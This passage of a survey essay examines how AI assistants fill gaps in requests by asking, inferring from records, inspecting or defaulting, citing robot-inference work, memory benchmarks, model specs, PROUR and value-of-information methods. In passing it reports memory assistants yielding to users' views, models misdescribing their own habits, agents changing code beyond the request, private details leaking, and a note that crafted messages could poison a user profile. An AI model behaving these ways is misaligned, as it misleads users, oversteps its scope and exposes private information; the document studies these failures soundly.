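*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *p*(past actions ending in *s*₀ | θ)

It then chooses the θ that makes the present state most probable. The calculation assumes that Alice usually picks the better action but chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good. The robot plans using both the inferred wants and its explicit instruction.

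In small simulated worlds, the robot walked around the vase. It also picked apples without any instruction, after seeing a basket with two apples in it near some trees. A simpler rule of changing as little as possible also saved the vase but left the apples on the trees. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot broke it, because an intact vase there was no evidence of what she wanted.

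The original algorithm needed a complete model of how its world worked and a hand-made list of the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced both with learned models, and recovered fairly good behaviour in simulated robots from a handful of observed states. This approach suits household robots. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) tests whether a robot can put away new groceries to match a person's existing pantry arrangement. A system in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) learns where a user puts things and uses a language model when its confidence is low. For office work, *InfoOrgBench* (2026) mentions an agent that files research papers into a user's existing folders.

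RepoNorm reads code in a similar way. It found that two Jinja functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list, and tentatively inferred that all functions that reduce a list to one value should do the same. It then searched for counterexamples and found that the functions for adding numbers and joining text return zero and an empty string instead, so it narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item from the list. This check matters because a pattern in someone's work may be an accident, or may hold in only one part of it.

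Similar reasoning applies to the sign-up page. If all the other forms on the site have checks against bots, somebody took the trouble to add them, and the new page should probably have one too. If none do, the agent can conclude very little, because the company, like Alice with the distant vase, may never have had to deal with the problem until now.

### When records mislead

Records often leave out the current situation, such as yesterday's meeting about the fake accounts. Participants in the GUM studies said the system missed what they did on their phones, and that one e-mail account didn't represent their lives. The obvious fix is to connect more sources, such as the calendar and the phone.

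*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that works with 200 artificial users. To create them, the researchers started with real social media activity, mixed the histories of similar people to protect their privacy, and had GPT-5.5 add chats, calendars and personalities. The best of eight set-ups scored 53.7% overall. One task was to notice a likely mistake, as when a user whose flight leaves from JFK airport in New York asks about trains to Newark. No set-up scored above 12.5% on this task, although the necessary facts were in the records. More access therefore helps only if the assistant also notices which recorded facts matter.

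Habits also change. A model can account for this by giving old statements less weight, as the GUM does, or by looking for repeated signs that a preference has shifted. The set-ups in *PersonaMem-v3* scored between 57% and 80% on questions about changed preferences. They scored between 45% and 60% when they had to rank posts before and after a short-term interest, such as one tied to a trip, had ended, but the two tasks use different scoring methods, so the comparison is loose. Even a perfect system would lag behind, because a change shows up in someone's activity only after they have acted on it.

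A harder problem is that people's behaviour reflects what they could do as well as what they liked. Someone who always books the cheapest flight may hate early departures but be unable to afford anything better. Jiang and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. A person who scrolls past a post may dislike it or just be busy, so their method waits for a repeated pattern before drawing a conclusion. This helps rule out one-off causes but not lasting constraints, because a thrifty traveller and a poor one could both book cheap flights for ten years.

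Shah's robot had a similar problem. It saw that one battery was gone and the toy train was running, and inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The evidence fitted either explanation. A choice made without the constraint, such as a flight that an employer paid for, would distinguish them. If the records contain no such choice, the assistant has to ask or treat its guess as weak.

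A profile can also do harm when it is accurate but irrelevant to the request. In an example from *PersistBench* (2026), a user who once nearly drowned and now fears deep water asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. The assistant has a note about this history, so it warns them about their phobia instead of recommending films. *OP-Bench* (2026) traces such failures to systems that retrieve irrelevant memories and to models that then give those memories too much weight. Memory can also make assistants defer too much to users. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), assistants with memory gave in to the user's views in 38% to 45% of test cases where they should have stayed objective, compared with 19% for assistants without memory.

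Defenders of profiles can answer that an assistant should be more selective about what it uses. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by whether a person would think of them in the situation. A taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may be worth considering when the user orders dinner, while being vegetarian should always affect the order. Models can already be selective to some extent. In *PersonaMem-v3*, they scored 75% to 87% at leaving personal details out of answers to general questions, but 38% to 77% at not mentioning a sensitive event.

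### The cost in privacy

An assistant that can infer a lot about someone can also reveal a lot about them. Much of the research here uses contextual integrity, the idea that information should move only in ways that suit the setting where a person shared it. For example, an illness someone mentions to a doctor doesn't belong in a loan application. *CIMemories*, a benchmark that *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes, tests this with invented people who each have over 100 stored details, and asks assistants to write things like a letter to a landlord. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, leading models disclosed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) treats memory as a version of this problem over time, since something a person discloses in one conversation can turn up in a later one.

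The GUM's filter caught most but not all such cases. Participants in the e-mail study flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations. One person was surprised to see the names of friends, who had never agreed to be in anyone's profile. Another found statements based on a phishing e-mail, which the system had treated as evidence of the user's interests. An attacker could exploit this by sending messages designed to change the assistant's profile of someone.

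Shaikh and colleagues recommend keeping the profile and the models on the user's own computer or on servers the user controls. That would keep a company from reading the records, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from putting a private fact in the wrong letter. In their studies, the researchers ran the models on their own servers, and one participant said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the researcher. Still, two of the five participants wanted to keep using it afterwards.

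The privacy objection is much weaker against a coding agent that reads a project's code and instruction file. The developers wrote both for whoever works on the project, and the agent learns little about anyone's private life from them. Most of the privacy loss comes from wide access to a person's messages and screen, which an assistant needs mainly to infer facts about the user, their tastes and their personal goals. Asking about these instead lets people decide what to disclose each time, an advantage that the efficiency argument leaves out.

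## The case for proceeding on defaults

An assistant that proceeds on a default doesn't need the user's time or private records. An agent redoing the sign-up page this way could have a version ready in a few minutes, and the user could then point out anything wrong with it.

Much of what a request leaves out doesn't matter to the person who made it. The sign-up request doesn't specify the spacing between the fields, the error message for a mistyped password, or the name of the file for the new styles. The agent has to settle many details like these, and most users would accept any sensible choice.

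When a choice does matter, it is often easy to change afterwards. If the agent puts the logo on the left and the user wants it in the centre, a one-line reply fixes it. Writing that reply takes about as long as answering a question would have, and users who are happy with the logo on the left don't have to write anything.

A draft also gives people something to react to. A manager who can't describe the look they want may see within seconds that a page is too crowded, just as visitors to Taylor's librarians might recognise a book they couldn't describe. A draft can even bring out an unstated goal, such as keeping out fake accounts, if the manager sees a form with only two fields and realises that it would let more of them in.

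### Lazy prompting

In *The Benefits of Lazy Prompting*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng finds it sometimes faster to send a short, imprecise prompt, look at the result, and add context only if the result is poor, although the standard advice is to give a model all the context it needs. Many developers already paste pages of error messages into a model without any instructions, and most models infer that they want an explanation and a fix.

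Ng sets strict conditions on this. The user must be able to judge the output quickly, so a lazy prompt is a bad idea if finding a mistake requires laboriously running the code. It is also pointless when the model has no chance of guessing right, such as when the user wants a particular program for converting PDFs to text. It doesn't suit prompts that a developer writes into software, because nobody will read and correct each output. Ng calls lazy prompting an advanced technique, for people who have already learned how much context is enough. For some problems, Ng spends 30 minutes writing a two-page prompt.

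These conditions limit how far the argument applies to assistants. Lazy prompters know what they have left out and plan to check the result. An assistant can't easily tell whether a short prompt came from someone like that or from someone who doesn't realise anything is missing. Ng's impression is that people give models too little context more often than too much, which suggests that the second kind of user is common.

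### Where defaults come from

The simplest default is to assume the most common case. In one example from the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester, instead of first asking whether they meant the one in Minnesota.

Other defaults come from the conventions of a field. In another of the spec's examples, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript, and the model changes the function name `read_config` to `readConfig`. The request doesn't mention names, but JavaScript programmers usually write them that way. A convention like this is a fairly safe default because the people who will work with the result expect it.

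A default can also come from a stereotype of the user. This idea goes back to Grundy, a program Elaine Rich described in 1979 that acted as a librarian and recommended novels. Grundy asked people to describe themselves in a few words, some of which triggered stereotypes, or sets of guesses about what such a person would like. The word "athletic" might lead it to guess that someone liked thrills and had little interest in romance. Each guess had a confidence rating, which helped the program decide between conflicting stereotypes. If the person turned down a book, Grundy asked why and revised its guesses about them. Rich used stereotypes so that the program could quickly start treating people as individuals after learning very little about them.

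Stereotyping falls between inferring and defaulting. The assistant uses a person's own words to infer which group they belong to, then makes the same assumptions about everyone in that group. An athletic reader who loves romance novels will get the wrong book recommendation until they object. Some stereotypes add nothing to the answer. When a user asks what questions to put to their nurse, the Model Spec counts "You should ask her" as a mistake. Most nurses are women, so the guess would usually be right, but the answer works just as well without assuming the nurse's gender.

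Many of a model's defaults are by-products of training that nobody chose. When a request doesn't specify length, tone or the reader's level of knowledge, the model produces whatever its training made likely, and research agents can fill gaps in the same way. The result may match what most users want, or only what was most common in the training data. Developers can replace some of these defaults with deliberate choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as a model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, and argues that writing them down makes behaviour predictable. People can then anticipate what a model will do without spelling out every detail.

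### Stated defaults, unstated defaults and alternatives

An agent that finishes the sign-up page might add, "I kept the five current fields and assumed you want more sign-ups." The user can read this in a few seconds, and it reveals an assumption they could easily miss if they only looked at the page. An assistant can usually include such a statement, even when the user limits the format. In the JavaScript example, the developer wants only code, so the model states in a code comment that it assumed Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript outside a browser.

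A stated default protects only a user who reads it and understands what depends on it. If the agent lists forty assumptions, the user will probably miss the one about the goal. The assumptions worth stating are those that the user might disagree with and can't see in the result. The agent doesn't need to mention the colour of a button, for example, because the user can see it.

For work that is hard to undo, the assistant can state its defaults before it starts. In the Model Spec's example of a business trip to London, the assistant lists what it is about to book, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. The user can then fill half a dozen gaps with one reply, even just "yes".

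A third option is to offer alternatives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that developers instruct the model to respond to an ambiguous question by either asking one to three precise questions or presenting two or three plausible interpretations with clearly labelled assumptions. For the sign-up page, the agent could build a two-field version to get more sign-ups and a longer version with an e-mail confirmation to get fewer fakes. The user could then choose without having to state the goal. However, alternatives take more work to produce and compare, and they help only if they differ in the respect that matters. Three colour schemes for the two-field form, for example, would not address fake accounts.

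### What developers tell their models to do

Under the Model Spec, an assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should first try to fill gaps from the context, files or the web, and turn to the user only if it is still uncertain. Even then, it should usually "take a stab" at the request and tell the user what further information would help, unless the request is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. Where possible, it should ask its questions while doing preliminary work.

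The spec's examples show that deciding when to guess takes judgement. Someone who asks for the roster of "the giants" could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo. Under the spec, the assistant should ask which team the user means or cover all three, unless it remembers that the user is a San Francisco fan. OpenAI doesn't explain why the assistant may guess about Rochester but not about the Giants. Presumably people are much more likely to mean one particular Rochester, but no Giants team is likely enough to assume.

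A request for help with a Valentine's card to the user's husband also calls for questions about the tone and special memories because, according to OpenAI, a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation". This limits the argument for drafts, since a generic card is easy to discard but contains nothing about the husband for the user to react to.

The advice on guessing is a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the spec, so users and developers can make an assistant ask more or less often. The rules about keeping to an agreed scope and limiting side effects are at the highest level, so no user or developer can override them. This version of the spec dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update covered topics such as false premises and being clear about a model's capabilities. The notes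 list no change to the advice on assumptions and questions in either update, though they mention small edits in both without describing them.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 distinguishes between a user's immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata. This implies that a good default serves the likely purpose of a request and respects standards the user hasn't mentioned.

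An assistant can go too far in inferring the purpose of a request. An agent that fixes one bug and then rewrites three other functions may be right that the user wants a working program, but still make changes the user didn't want. Under the Model Spec, an assistant may advise a user on how to deal with a difficult colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. Anthropic uses its constitution in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like. OpenAI usually writes the spec up to three months ahead of its models and acknowledges that the models don't yet fully follow it.

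### What agents actually do

*AgentHabit* gives some idea of how often agents state their assumptions. Song and colleagues had each of the 18 models attempt each of the 86 tasks three times, for a total of 4,644 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, imitating writing styles from real chat logs and answering questions from private notes about the user's situation. Another model then identified the first missing fact that could change the result, and sorted the agent's first response to it into one of five categories:

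- asking and waiting for the answer
- answering and asking at the same time
- going ahead on a stated assumption
- going ahead on an unstated assumption
- leaving out whatever depended on the missing fact

Across 14 of the models, agents went ahead on a stated assumption in an average of 35.5% of the cases where necessary information was missing. The rest fell into the other four categories, in proportions that differed by model. A separate measure of when agents asked questions found that they asked both before and after their first substantial answer in an average of only 15.9% of runs.

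The models' descriptions of their own habits were unreliable, so a user can't find out how an assistant fills gaps just by asking it. When Song and colleagues asked the 14 models how they typically handle missing information, they answered 62% of the time that they state their assumptions and go ahead. Asked about the timing of their questions, the models chose "both before and after" 91% of the time.

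Changing the habit with an instruction is also hard. The researchers told each of two Gemma models to handle missing information in whichever way it used least often. That approach's share of cases rose from 1.6% to 11.6% in the larger model and stayed at 1.6% in the smaller one. But an instruction to use decorative symbols throughout raised that behaviour in the smaller model from 3% to 97%. A model's rarest behaviour is hard to bring about, so an instruction to state assumptions might work better in a model that already does so sometimes.

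These percentages are approximate. The model that sorted the responses agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 84% of labels, but any two annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. The researchers also chose tasks that can be done in many reasonable ways, so the rates may not hold for ordinary requests.

### Whom defaults suit

The main objection to defaults is that they serve some people better than others. The Model Spec tells an assistant to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, but many users differ from the average in ways that matter. For example, a positive answer to "Is coffee good for you?" may suit most readers but mislead someone with high blood pressure.

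In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the people judging an answer know who asked and why. They started with 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. Three models all labeled 1,881 of these as needing more context, which the researchers represented as follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Human checkers considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

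More than half of the queries needed context, which is evidence against the claim that most gaps don't matter, although a model told to look for missing context may well overestimate how much is missing. The queries also had an average of about nine follow-up questions each. Few people who want help with a pumpkin pie would answer nine questions first, so an assistant would have to fill most of these gaps without asking.

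The researchers then had people and language models compare pairs of answers from different models. They gave the context to nobody, to the judges alone, or to both the judges and the models that wrote the answers. Knowing the context raised agreement among the human judges by 3 to 9 percentage points, though only the largest increase was statistically significant. Agreement among the language-model judges rose by 3 to 11 points. Judges with the context also gave fewer reasons based on style and more based on content. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash show how preferences changed, with ties making up the rest of each total.

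| Who had the context | Human judges preferred GPT-4o / Gemini | Language-model judges preferred GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Judges and answering models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

In the middle row, which concerns default answers, the language models reversed their preference when they learned the context, while the human judges' preference stayed almost unchanged. The human preference reversed only when the answers themselves were written for the context. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that language models check each stated requirement more systematically than people do. None of the comparisons set a default answer against a tailored one from the same model, which would have shown more directly how much worse the missing context made the answer for the user.

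In a second analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers from 1 to 5 for their relevance to different kinds of user. The answers appeared to best fit people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. They also suited readers with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Human ratings of 75 queries correlated fairly well with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for income (0.28). Malaviya and colleagues say stronger agreement is needed to confirm the bias. The model is also old, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

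Defenders of defaults can reply that the objection applies mainly to unstated ones. An assistant answering a question about coffee can say that it is assuming a healthy adult and that people with high blood pressure should be more careful. This serves both groups, as long as readers know whether they have high blood pressure. Asking everyone about their health first would take longer and wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. When Malaviya and colleagues gave GPT-4o the user's details, it still adapted better to some users than to others, with large differences by age and gender.

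The reply leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the same people have to correct the defaults every time. Someone who fits the assumptions never has to think about them, while a user in Lagos may have to explain in every conversation that they don't pay in dollars. If the assistant remembers the correction, the user has to explain only once, though they give up some privacy. This unevenness is therefore a better reason to state defaults and remember corrections than to question every user.

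### When a default is unsafe

Proceeding on a default works only if someone notices a wrong guess in time to fix it. A user can see that a page is too crowded but often can't tell that medical information is wrong for them. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should ask for the name on the label. Guessing ibuprofen would be dangerous because someone who has to ask what a pill is for can't tell that the guess is wrong.

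The danger also grows with repetition. An agent that sorts ten thousand customer complaints using a mistaken idea of what counts as urgent will repeat the mistake throughout if nobody reads the results. Ng excludes this situation by ruling out lazy prompts inside software.

Other mistakes are easy to see, but only once it is too late to fix them, such as a payment to the wrong account or a text for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. The more harm a mistake would do, the less likely it has to be before a question is worth asking, and for actions like these even a small chance may be enough. OpenAI tells an agent that is unsure what the user wants to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding as low as possible.

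Sometimes the agent can choose a default that is easy to reverse instead of asking a question. If a user wants old promotional e-mails deleted, the Model Spec's preferred response is to propose archiving them, so that the user can recover any that matter, and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them. OpenAI also warns against asking for confirmation of every trivial step, because users may start approving everything automatically.

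Missing context may be safe to leave unfilled at one stage of a task but not at the next. An agent that doesn't know whether the company wants more sign-ups or fewer fake accounts can build a page on a test site, where a wrong guess wastes only the work of building it. Before it publishes the page to real customers, it should make sure someone has confirmed the goal.

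## Choosing the remedy by kind of gap or by expected benefit

Researchers have proposed two ways for an assistant to choose between asking, inferring, inspecting and using a default. In the first, the assistant works out where the missing information is and gets it from there. In the second, it estimates how well things would turn out if it asked, looked something up or went ahead, subtracts the time and effort each would take, and picks the option with the highest expected benefit, whatever kind of gap it faces.

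The two approaches often agree. The framework of the sign-up page is in the code, and reading the code is also the easiest way to identify it. They can disagree when the agent isn't certain whether the company wants more sign-ups or fewer fake accounts. The user knows the answer, which is a reason to ask. But if the agent is fairly sure of the goal and could redo the page in minutes, a draft may be less trouble for the user than a question.

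### Where the doubt comes from

Li and colleagues, whose example was the "later" flight, built the first approach into a system called PROUR. At each step, a language model proposes five readings of the user's goal, writing each without seeing the others. It then suggests next actions for each reading, pools the suggestions, and estimates how probable each action would be if a given reading were correct.

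PROUR then works out how much of the doubt about the next action comes from the user's goal. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and 1 bit when two actions are equally likely. If *p*ₖ stands for the probabilities under reading *k*, and *p̄* for their average over all *K* readings, then

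disagreement between readings = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p*ₖ)

doubt within readings = (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p*ₖ)

Suppose "later" is equally likely to mean this evening or tomorrow. The agent would certainly book the 6 p.m. flight on the first reading and the 9 a.m. flight on the second. Each reading has an entropy of 0, but averaging them gives each flight a probability of one half, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The disagreement between the readings, which only the traveller can settle, is therefore 1 bit, and the doubt within them is 0.

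Now suppose the agent has to choose between changing the booking and cancelling it to book again. It doesn't know the fare rules, so the choice is 50/50 on both readings. The average still has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each reading, so the disagreement between readings is 0 and the doubt within them is 1 bit. The agent can resolve that doubt by checking the airline's rules.

PROUR asks the user if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. If only the doubt within readings exceeds its own threshold, PROUR inspects the records and rules. If neither does, the agent acts. PROUR addresses goals first because the right thing to look up may depend on them. For example, the agent has to establish which day the traveller means before it can search that day's flights.

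This order doesn't make every conversation start with a question, because PROUR compares only the next action. If both readings begin with opening the traveller's booking, they don't differ yet, so the agent opens it without asking.

The method can miss a gap, because five readings from one model may share the same mistake and so prompt no question. Doubt within a reading also doesn't always mean that a fact is missing. An agent that finds two file names equally suitable has 1 bit of doubt, but it gains nothing by searching the project for an answer.

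### How much PROUR helps

Li and colleagues tested PROUR on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agent and most of PROUR ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the researchers trained an even smaller one to write the questions. They rewarded the question-writing model by how much each reply raised the probability that model assigned to the user's true goal or, when inspecting, to the next action in a reference solution.

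| Method | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Ask-before-Plan, the best earlier method | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.6% | 23.5 |
| PROUR, asking only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, inspecting only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR, with a prompted model choosing | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

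PROUR's average success rate of 28.17% was 4.57 percentage points higher than that of Ask-before-Plan, which predicts what to ask before planning. PROUR also took 2.17 fewer steps. The success rates are low because the models are small. PROUR also helped a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose success rate rose from 37.1% to 48.2%.

Good questions seem to contribute at least as much to PROUR's gain as choosing the right source. PROUR lost three points when it could only ask, and 5.7 points when it could still choose the source but used an untrained version of its question writer. Inspecting alone raised the average by about 5.5 points over the agent alone, less than asking alone did, even though about nine in ten of the gaps in such tasks concerned the company's systems. This is possibly because the agent could already use the company's tools in every version.

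The thresholds are a practical weakness because they have to suit the model. Another model, GLM-4-32B, had a success rate of 33.3% with the thresholds for Qwen3-8B and 37.0% with its own. More checking also stopped helping after a point. PROUR did slightly better with a limit of 16 checks per task (29.4%) than with no limit, perhaps because later checks added redundant material.

Theory also supports paying attention to sources. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty survives any amount of data from one source but disappears after a single observation from another. For example, an agent could read every old ticket in the company's tracker without learning about yesterday's meeting, while one question to the user would reveal it. In the proof, whether an uncertainty can be resolved depends on the source as well as the uncertainty, so the kind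 of gap settles the remedy only if it reliably indicates which sources have the answer.

### What an answer is worth

The benefit approach starts from the decision the agent has to make. Its central idea is the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966 as the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces the idea from Howard to Russell and Wefald, who applied it in 1991 to a program's decisions about its own reasoning, and to Rao and Daumé, who used it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions.

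Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version for AI assistants. Let *b*(θ) be the probability the assistant assigns to each possible goal θ, and let *U*(θ, *a*) be how good action *a* would be if θ were the goal. Acting now is worth as much as the best action is expected to bring:

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

An answer *y* to question *q* changes the probabilities to *b*_y, and may change which action is best. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

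VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*_y) − *V*(*b*)

The assistant should ask if this is more than the question costs the user in time and effort.

For the sign-up page, suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user wants more sign-ups and a 0.3 probability that they want fewer fakes. The page is worth 10 if it serves the right goal and 2 if it serves the wrong one. Acting on the more likely goal has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If the user reliably answers correctly, asking first leads to a page worth 10. The answer therefore adds 2.4, and asking is worthwhile if the burden of the question is less than that.

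The result changes if mistakes are easy to fix. If fully correcting a wrong page subtracts 2 from the value of 10, a wrong first guess is still worth 8. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Asking a question first subtracts 1, which leaves 9, so the agent should build the page and correct it if the user complains.

| Situation, when a question costs 1 | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
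| A wrong page stays wrong | 7.6 | 9 |
| The user can always correct a wrong page, at a cost of 2 | 9.4 | 9 |
| The same, but half of the wrong pages stay wrong | 8.5 | 9 |
| A wrong page stays wrong, but records raise the likelier goal to 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 |

This calculation covers all four remedies. Inferring supplies the probabilities, as in the last row. Inspecting is another way to get an answer, and it often takes less time or effort than asking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that can check details of its surroundings, such as the format of a file it hasn't opened, when each check reduces the eventual reward. Defaulting is the right choice when no answer is worth the time or effort of getting it.

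The calculation also accounts for the stakes, which PROUR's thresholds leave out. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, the assistant either guessed an animal, with a correct guess worth 1, or diagnosed an illness, with a correct diagnosis worth 10. An assistant equally unsure in both cases has more reason to ask about the illness, but a fixed confidence threshold would have it ask in both cases or in neither. Across four types of task with varying penalties for asking questions, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

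In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual division of uncertainty into chance ("aleatoric") and lack of knowledge ("epistemic"), because researchers use each label for several different quantities. PROUR borrows these labels for disagreement between readings and doubt within them. Bickford Smith's team instead proposes a definition that includes the stakes, measuring uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects even after choosing the best available action. By that measure, an agent unsure which of two equally good file names to use has no uncertainty.

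### Letting the user correct mistakes

REVOIR, a system presented in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), makes this comparison and allows for corrections. It lists several possible intentions behind a request and gives each a rough probability based on how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates how a user with each intention would answer, and estimates how good its response would be after each answer. It also estimates the value of responding at once, including what it could gain from a correction. REVOIR asks only if the best question has a higher estimated value than responding at once, once the effort involved is counted.

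The first test used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose preferences were among the examples in its prompt. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it did about as well as that agent while asking one eleventh as many questions.

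The second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. In one condition the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model and a generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final and 2.6 when the user could correct it. Including corrections, the user in the second condition still had to clarify only 3.9 times.

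A variant designed to maximise certainty about the user's intention, whether or not that improved the answer, asked almost as many questions when its answer could be corrected (8.5) as when it was final (9.1). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that this strategy, known as maximising information gain, is a special case of their method in which certainty is the only reward.

REVOIR's answers to these questions were only slightly better than an ordinary agent's. With the small Llama model and final answers, its best average score was 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for an agent that reasoned in writing before each step. REVOIR also processed four to eight times as much text. Its main advantage in this setting is that it adjusts how much it asks.

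The comparison also depends on which options it includes. In one result, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with some reasoning, it outscored every method that asked questions, because it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalise the extra length, although a user might mind it.

### How well people correct mistakes

Simulated users make corrections look more reliable than they are. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played the manager of a business while an agent planned its routes, shifts or production. The manager knew things the records didn't show, such as a truck that had broken down that morning. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

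A bare "No, that's wrong" is enough when only two goals are possible, as in the sign-up example, but it helps much less when there are ten. The agents in this study usually found a workable plan within two more tries, so vague replies still seem to help, but with more time and effort needed for each correction.

People may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read logged conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulated user rejected, and six of those conflicted with what the simulated user was supposed to mean. The sample is small, but the finding weakens the case for acting first where the user can't easily check the result.

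### Facts of the same kind can differ in value

Tang and colleagues also tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter. They gave each hidden fact a value by computing how much a planner could lose by not knowing it. The loss of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The value of a fact is then

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

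Regret is the loss the planner still risks after choosing the safest plan. It is 0 if one plan is best whatever the missing context turns out to be. Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without probabilities, which helps when nobody can estimate them well.

In one task, an agent plans rides for two vans. The first has to be back by 10:00, earlier than the records show, and the regret from not knowing this is 0.353. The second has to be back by 10:40, and the regret from not knowing this is 0, because the best plan already meets that deadline. Both deadlines are facts about the environment that only the manager knows, and the agent can learn each by asking one question. The agent therefore can't use the kind of gap or its source to decide which question to ask.

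A fact can change the result a lot without being worth knowing in advance. In a candy-making task, a rise in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price wouldn't save any money. A rise in the price of maltose does change the best recipe, so the agent should ask about the maltose price.

The agents were poor at telling which facts would change the plan. Before submitting a first attempt, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of the matching facts that didn't. On most of the large tasks, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions on each of these tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that changed the plan.

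The van task also shows a limitation of REVOIR, which looks only one question ahead. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. An agent using REVOIR would therefore give the ride limit no value at the start and might never ask about it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that looking one question ahead is short-sighted, though looking further would require much more computation.

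### Kind as a shortcut

Estimating the expected benefit requires knowing who can answer, how much effort the answer would take, and how hard a mistake would be to undo. The kind of gap gives a rough idea of all three. An agent can usually look up facts about the environment with little effort, while a short answer from the user can prevent a serious mistake about the goal. Mistakes about the user's taste tend to be easy to see and change, but a mistake about a fact such as the user's medical condition may go unnoticed.

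With these typical values, the best remedy by the calculation is usually to inspect when the gap concerns the environment, to ask when it concerns goals or important user facts, and to start with a draft when it concerns taste. On this view, the rule based on kind summarizes the calculation's results in ordinary cases and will fail in unusual ones. For example, the broken-down truck is part of the environment, but no file mentions it, so the agent has to ask.

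A summary is useful because the full calculation takes a lot of computation. PROUR can need 30 model calls to make one decision, and REVOIR has to simulate several conversations before it asks a question. A rule such as "read the code before asking about it" needs no simulation. Russell and Wefald's work on reasoning about reasoning gives a principled basis for using such rules. When thinking uses up time or computation, following a simple rule sometimes gives a better overall result than calculating.

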